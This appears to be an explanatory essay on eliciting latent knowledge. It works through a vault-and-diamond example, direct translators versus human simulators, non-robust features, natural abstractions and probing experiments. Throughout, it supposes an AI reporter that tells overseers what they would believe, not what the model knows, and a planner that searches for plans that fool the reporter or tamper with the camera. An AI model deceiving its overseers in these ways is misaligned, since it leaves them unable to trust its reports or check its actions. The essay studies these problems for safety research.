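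Training does not easily separate a translator that reports what the vision model knows from a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, because both give the same answers on every scene that people can judge correctly. If people mislabel a scene, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistake.

A difference in ontology makes the problem harder. A direct translator has to define each human concept in the AI system's terms, and these definitions get longer as the system's ontology moves further from the human one. A human simulator has to model how people reason, and the size of that model does not depend on the system. Christiano and colleagues give the example of counting the people in a room using a system that represents only low-level physics. Each extra layer between people and physics, from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields, could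 make the definition of a person more complex. A training method that favours simple programs might therefore produce a direct translator when the ontologies are similar and a human simulator when they are very different, even though a correct translation exists either way.

Limiting the reporter's computing time might help, since a direct translator can reuse work the system has already done. Christiano and colleagues found a way this might fail too, but they consider limiting time more promising than limiting complexity.

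They do not expect an AI system to replace ordinary objects with atoms or fields. They worry more about "messy" mismatches, in which people would not even recognise the system's variables as abstractions. In the worst case, the net that predicts best has no variables for "diamond" or "robber". People might still find the right correspondence by studying how the net makes its predictions, but nobody has a general method for doing so.

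#### Which questions need an answer

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. Suppose an AI system represents a room as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. The system has no variable for a chair that persists over time, but it should still answer "yes" unless someone has swapped the chair.

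A system can even answer in terms of a theory that it does not share. In another of their examples, the system attributes flu to viruses, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. If a virus makes ten guests ill after a party, the system can answer that miasma was present, but it should not say so if a poisoner made them ill. Different ontologies therefore do not prevent translation as long as the human word corresponds to something real in the case at hand.

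The researchers also list informal signs that a model knows a fact. One is that some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with the fact, and the model has lower loss because of this correlation. Information that is present in a model but does not affect its predictions would lack this sign, though they do not treat any of the signs as necessary for knowledge.

### Faithful or meaningful explanations

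Ilyas and colleagues doubt that explanations of a standard model's predictions can be both faithful and meaningful to people. They argue that standard training produces models that rely on non-robust features, which people cannot make sense of. A faithful explanation must include whatever a prediction relies on, so it would have to include these features, and people would not find it meaningful.

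Some methods make explanations easier to read by building in assumptions about what an explanation should look like. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these methods may hide features the model uses. They recommend building human assumptions into the model's training instead, so their argument applies to models trained in the usual way, not to every possible model.

Some interpretability researchers argue that adversarial examples mostly come from useful features, though some are bugs. The retraining results are hard to explain otherwise, and Nakkiran had to add a special term to his attack to get adversarial examples that taught a new network almost nothing. A mathematical approximation gives weaker support. Very wide networks that start with very small weights behave much like a simpler method called a kernel machine, whose features researchers can calculate from the data without training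 a network. Some of these features are useful but hard to interpret, although real networks may not rely on them.

Other evidence fits either view. The same perturbation might fool two networks because they use the same features, or because training on the same task gave them the same faults. Adversarial training might lower accuracy because it removes useful features, or just because it limits what a network can learn.

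If useful but uninterpretable features are common, there may be a trade-off between a model's accuracy and how well people can understand it. Researchers who look for familiar concepts inside a standard network might never fully explain its behaviour, though a complete explanation might exist in terms that people don't find intuitive. Researchers who hold this view favour building models that are robust and interpretable from the start.

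The evidence that useful non-robust features exist is stronger than the evidence that people cannot understand them. The retraining experiments did not test people's understanding, and ophthalmologists learned some of the unfamiliar retinal cues in about 15 minutes. Crawford's team also found that the balance between features and bugs depends on the perturbation budget.

Even if the pessimists are right about explanations, direct translation requires less. The vault's overseers can reject a plan once they learn that the camera will not show what is really happening, without understanding how the tampering works or how the model detected it. Without an explanation, they would lose one way of checking the answer, but the answer could still be faithful and meaningful.

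### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to expect translation to be fairly easy. An abstraction is a short summary that keeps the information relevant for prediction, such as "tree" instead of the position of every leaf. According to the hypothesis, some abstractions are natural, meaning that a wide variety of cognitive systems come to use them. If "diamond" is one of these, a capable video model would probably represent diamonds, and a direct translator could be short.

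*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, argues that systems share abstractions mainly because the systems are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera might have no concept of blue. Two systems with identical cameras might still develop different abstractions if they have different goals or memory limits.

The essay illustrates this with a game on a grid of 36 black and white squares. The player moves a cursor, changes the colours of squares, and scores points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. A short program for this game would probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". A program of unlimited length could list what to do at each square without using either concept. If the rules instead rewarded white squares around the edge and black ones in the middle, a short program would use "edge" and "middle". This thought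 experiment shows how abstractions could differ but doesn't measure how often they do.

A defender of the hypothesis replies in the comments that systems with different senses can still share abstractions, though they may need greater capabilities to reach them. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but they developed useful concepts of both. The defender argues that different goals should not prevent agreement either, as long as those goals require general-purpose capabilities, and accepts that a lack of agreement between such systems would count against the hypothesis. More specialised systems may use only some of the natural abstractions.

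An ImageNet classifier is a specialised system scored on 1,000 labels, so the hypothesis makes no firm prediction about whether the classifier will represent whole shapes. Texture bias therefore does not refute the hypothesis. The classifier's use of human categories does not confirm it either, because people chose those categories.

Networks trained without labels are a better test of the hypothesis. DINOv2, which learned without category labels, came close to human performance on visual anagrams, as the hypothesis predicts. Model metamers are evidence against it because they show that standard networks are insensitive to different things from one another, which we would not expect if the networks had all arrived at the same summaries.

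#### Real properties and artifacts

A pattern that several networks detect but people can't see could be like infrared light, a real property that people can study with instruments. Buckner also raises the possibility that some of these patterns are artifacts of the way a network processes images. A lens flare, for example, is an artifact rather than an object in the scene, but it is useful for prediction because it usually means a bright light is nearby.

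If a non-robust feature is an artifact, like a lens flare in a photograph, it would be a mistake to look for the thing in the world that it represents. People could still understand such a feature by learning how the network produces it. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of these artifacts before they can tell which features correspond to real properties. The retraining experiments do not show which features are artifacts, because an artifact can also predict the correct label.

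### Whether the odd features fade

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes its title from a 2018 disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, causing it to misclassify some unusual inputs. He did not think more computing power would remove the squiggles. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work if a network had enough capacity and data.

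The essay tentatively favours Christiano's view, citing an adversarially trained network that reads handwritten digits. To fool this network, an attacker has to make changes that people would also find meaningful, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make it look like a 7 or a 4. The visible perturbations in the experiment by Gaziv's team are further evidence that robust networks use some of the same cues as people.

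But the essay also describes an experiment that supports Yudkowsky. The researchers trained a network to separate points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on 10 million more. Yet its boundary was an ellipsoid, and most of the ellipsoid's axes had the wrong length, so parts of it lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, which left some points on the wrong side. A person could sort every point correctly by noticing that each is either 1 or 1.3 from the centre. The network had learned a category slightly different from the intended one, as in claim (c), but ordinary testing would almost never reveal the difference.

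In the discussion below the essay, one commenter objects that networks give too much weight to fine detail and answer confidently even when it conflicts with the overall shape. Another replies that this is not true at scale and seems specific to convolutional networks, and that different designs become more similar as they grow. The evidence discussed is ViT-22B's high shape bias. The first commenter asks whether size caused this or whether researchers had also changed the training and design to make models more like people. Smaller networks can become strongly shape-biased with suitable training, so size is not the only possible cause.

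The commenter who defends scale accepts that large models still have adversarial examples, but expects those examples to look less strange to people. If so, scale changes how much weight a model gives to visible evidence, as in claim (b), but doesn't stop it from using invisible evidence, as in claim (a). The commenter's optimism is therefore mostly about texture bias, which is not the strongest reason to think that translation would fail.

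### Information that a network stores but does not use

Texture bias would matter less for translation if networks represented shape but classified images by texture. To test whether they represent shape, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, on a network's internal activity while keeping the network's weights fixed.

Hermann and colleagues trained probes to identify the shape or the texture in the cue-conflict images from the activity of AlexNet and ResNet-50. Both networks had learned from ImageNet photographs cropped around the centre. With 16 categories, random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The table compares the probes with the networks' own answers:

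| | Shape, from a probe | Texture, from a probe | Network's answer matched shape | Network's answer matched texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, convolutional layers | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, before the final pooling | 66.2% | 80.9% | 16.3% | 41.1% |

The shape probe was right about four times as often as the networks gave the shape answer. The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on cue-conflict images and the networks were not. Reporting each probe's best accuracy during training also slightly inflates the figures. Even so, both networks clearly retain much more information about shape than their answers show.

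Shape information became harder to read in AlexNet's later layers and after ResNet-50's final pooling step, which averages each feature over all positions. A reporter that reads only the last layer might therefore miss information that was available in earlier layers.

#### What an untrained network already contains

A successful probe does not show that a network has learned anything about shape, because probes can also succeed on untrained networks. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested an untrained AlexNet on Navon figures, which are large letters made up of small ones. Probes on the last convolutional layer identified both the large and the small letters with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Random weights evidently preserve much of the information in an image. We would need to probe an untrained AlexNet on the earlier study's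 pictures to find out how much of that study's 77.9% came from training.

Hermann and Lampinen also made pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. When they trained a network to identify one of these properties, a probe could read that property more accurately than before, unless it was already perfectly readable. The probe read the other two less accurately than before but still better than chance, so training can suppress information without removing it.

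When two properties predicted the label equally well, the networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. This order matched how easily a probe could read each property before training. After training, the less strongly represented property was sometimes harder to read than before, even though it predicted every label. Shape ranked above texture here, unlike in most ImageNet networks, perhaps because the textures in these artificial pictures were harder to tell apart.

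*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) continues this research with similar coloured and textured shapes. It reports that the order in which a network learns features also biases its representations.

#### Information that a network cannot combine

In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a network could find by adding up weighted inputs. The other half contained a harder feature, which depended on how the inputs combined. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did.

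The network relied more on the easy feature than the harder one, even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time. Probes could recover the harder feature reliably only when the network was using it, and more flexible probes did little better. The network still kept information about many of the individual inputs, but not the combination that made them useful. A probe could read a single input from either half with about 80% accuracy, even when the associated feature was not predictive.

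This matters for translation because information about the pixels that show a diamond might survive in a model's activity even if nothing in the model represents a diamond. A powerful probe could perhaps combine that information, but then the probe, not the model, would be recognizing the diamond. A weak probe may instead miss a concept that the model stores in a more complicated way.

Comparisons of overall similarity can also miss information that a model stores. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to output both an easy feature and a hard one, and its representations were much like those of a network trained only on the easy one. A model that groups scenes by surface pattern may therefore still represent shape, but in a way that barely affects the overall grouping.

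#### What a probe cannot prove

A probe can show that information is available in a model, but not that the model uses it. One informal sign of knowledge, according to Christiano and colleagues, is that the information helps the model lower its loss. Researchers could look for this sign by changing the relevant activity and checking whether the model's predictions change as expected.

A probe might also detect something that only accompanies the object it is meant to find. If every training scene with a diamond also has a bright reflection on the pedestal, a probe for the diamond could work perfectly on those scenes by detecting the reflection. It would fail if someone replaced the diamond with a lamp that made the same reflection.

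Training a probe on human judgments creates a further risk. The probe is a small reporter, and it could become a human simulator instead of a direct translator. This is less of a problem with cue-conflict images because the researchers made them and know which photograph supplied the shape. No one has comparable records for a theft that fools every human observer.

### A diamond in the vault

The following three hypothetical cases extend the vault example. In each, a model predicts the next frames from the vault's camera, and its overseers ask whether the diamond is still there.

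Suppose the diamond's facets scatter light in a faint pattern that people cannot see on the screen. One of the model's variables rises when the pattern is present, and the model uses this variable to predict how the diamond will glitter when a guard's torch passes. A reporter can translate the variable as "the diamond is there" even though the overseers cannot see the evidence, which is claim (a). The overseers could check the answer by opening the vault on randomly chosen days, much as researchers check a retinal network against patients' records.

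The answer could still be wrong. If a thief leaves a device that scatters light in the same way, the variable will stay high after the diamond is gone. A direct translator would accurately report what the model represents, but that representation would be wrong, so translation alone does not protect the overseers from this error.

In the next case, the thief replaces the diamond with a glass ball that glitters like it. The variable that usually goes with diamonds follows the glitter, so it stays high. The model also stores the object's round outline, which it needs to draw the next frame, but the outline doesn't affect the diamond variable. This is an example of claim (b), because people can see both cues but would give more weight to the outline. A reporter that reads only the diamond variable will answer "yes". To give the correct answer, "no", it has to read the outline too and combine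 the cues differently from the model.

Finally, suppose that the model has a single variable for a diamond-like pattern at a given place, and that a real diamond and a flat picture of one put it in the same internal state:

$$z_{\text{diamond}}=z_{\text{picture}}$$

Then $T_i(z_{\text{diamond}})=T_i(z_{\text{picture}})$ for any function $T_i$, so no direct translator can tell the two situations apart. The model lacks the distinction the overseers are asking about, which is claim (c), so a better reporter would not help.

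Whether a model learns to distinguish a real diamond from a picture of one depends on its training footage. When a torch moves, the reflections on a real diamond shift, but those in a picture do not. A model with the same state for both would predict the same next frame and be wrong in at least one case, so it would learn the difference from footage with moving lights. Under fixed lighting, the two might always look the same.

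When the question is asked could also matter. If the thief swaps the diamond for the picture in view of the camera, the model has to represent something about the swap to predict those frames. Once the thief has left, the swap may no longer affect the footage, and the model could discard the information. The model might therefore contain a translatable answer during the theft but not an hour later.

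| Invented case | Claim | Can a reporter answer correctly? | Closest experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model detects the diamond from an invisible pattern | (a) | Yes, but people cannot see the reason | Retraining with fixed targets; medical images |
| The model stores the outline but classifies by glitter | (b) | Yes, if it reads both cues | Cue-conflict tests; probes for shape |
| The model has the same state for a diamond and its picture | (c) | No | Model metamers; visual anagrams; probes for the harder feature |

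None of the experiments in the last row exactly matches the case that row describes. Metamers show that a network can have nearly the same activity for two images that look completely different to people, but researchers make them from noise, and a thief would need a believable scene. Visual anagrams show that some networks fail to distinguish arrangements of the same parts, though others can. The failed probes in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment show that a network can lose a useful combination of inputs, but the network they tested processed lists of numbers, not pictures.

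### From labelled photographs to video

Most of the evidence comes from classifiers that learned their categories from human labels. A video model has to form its own categories, so agreement between classifiers and people is weak evidence about whether a video model would have a category for diamonds.

Predicting video requires information that classifying images does not. A patch of skin may be enough to identify an elephant, but not to predict where its leg will be in the next frame. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a video model may need to track objects, so representing whole objects would be more useful to it than to a network that only labels photographs.

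Results from other kinds of training give this some support. Li's team found that non-robust features helped little with filling in hidden parts of images or removing noise, and Jaini's team found that image generators had a very high shape bias. These results suggest that claims (a) and (b) may be less true of models that predict pixels. But the metamers of self-supervised networks were as hard to recognise as those of networks trained on labels, so claim (c) remains open. None of these experiments used a model that predicts video.

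Good predictions also do not guarantee that a model represents the object people care about. A diamond that covers 10 by 10 pixels of a 224 by 224 frame takes up about 0.2% of the picture. If training rewards low average error over all pixels, a model can do well while representing the diamond poorly. Representing the diamond would reduce the error more if its presence affected the rest of the scene, for example if guards came running when it disappeared.

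The research on classifiers applies more directly to the reporter than to the video model. A reporter that learns from human answers is a classifier trained on human labels, so it could learn non-robust features even if the video model represents the world much as people do. The system also searches for plans that get a favourable answer, much as an attacker searches for a perturbation. Suppose the reporter wrongly answers "the diamond is safe" for one plan in a million. A random plan would almost never fool it, but a search through 10 million plans would find about ten that do.

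Adversarial training might make the reporter more reliable, but it requires a set of possible attacks and a correct label for each altered input. With photographs, researchers assume that a small enough change leaves the label the same. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that this assumption does not carry over to judging the outcomes of an AI system's plans. A slightly different plan might move the diamond out of the vault, and the overseers would need another way to learn that the correct answer had changed.
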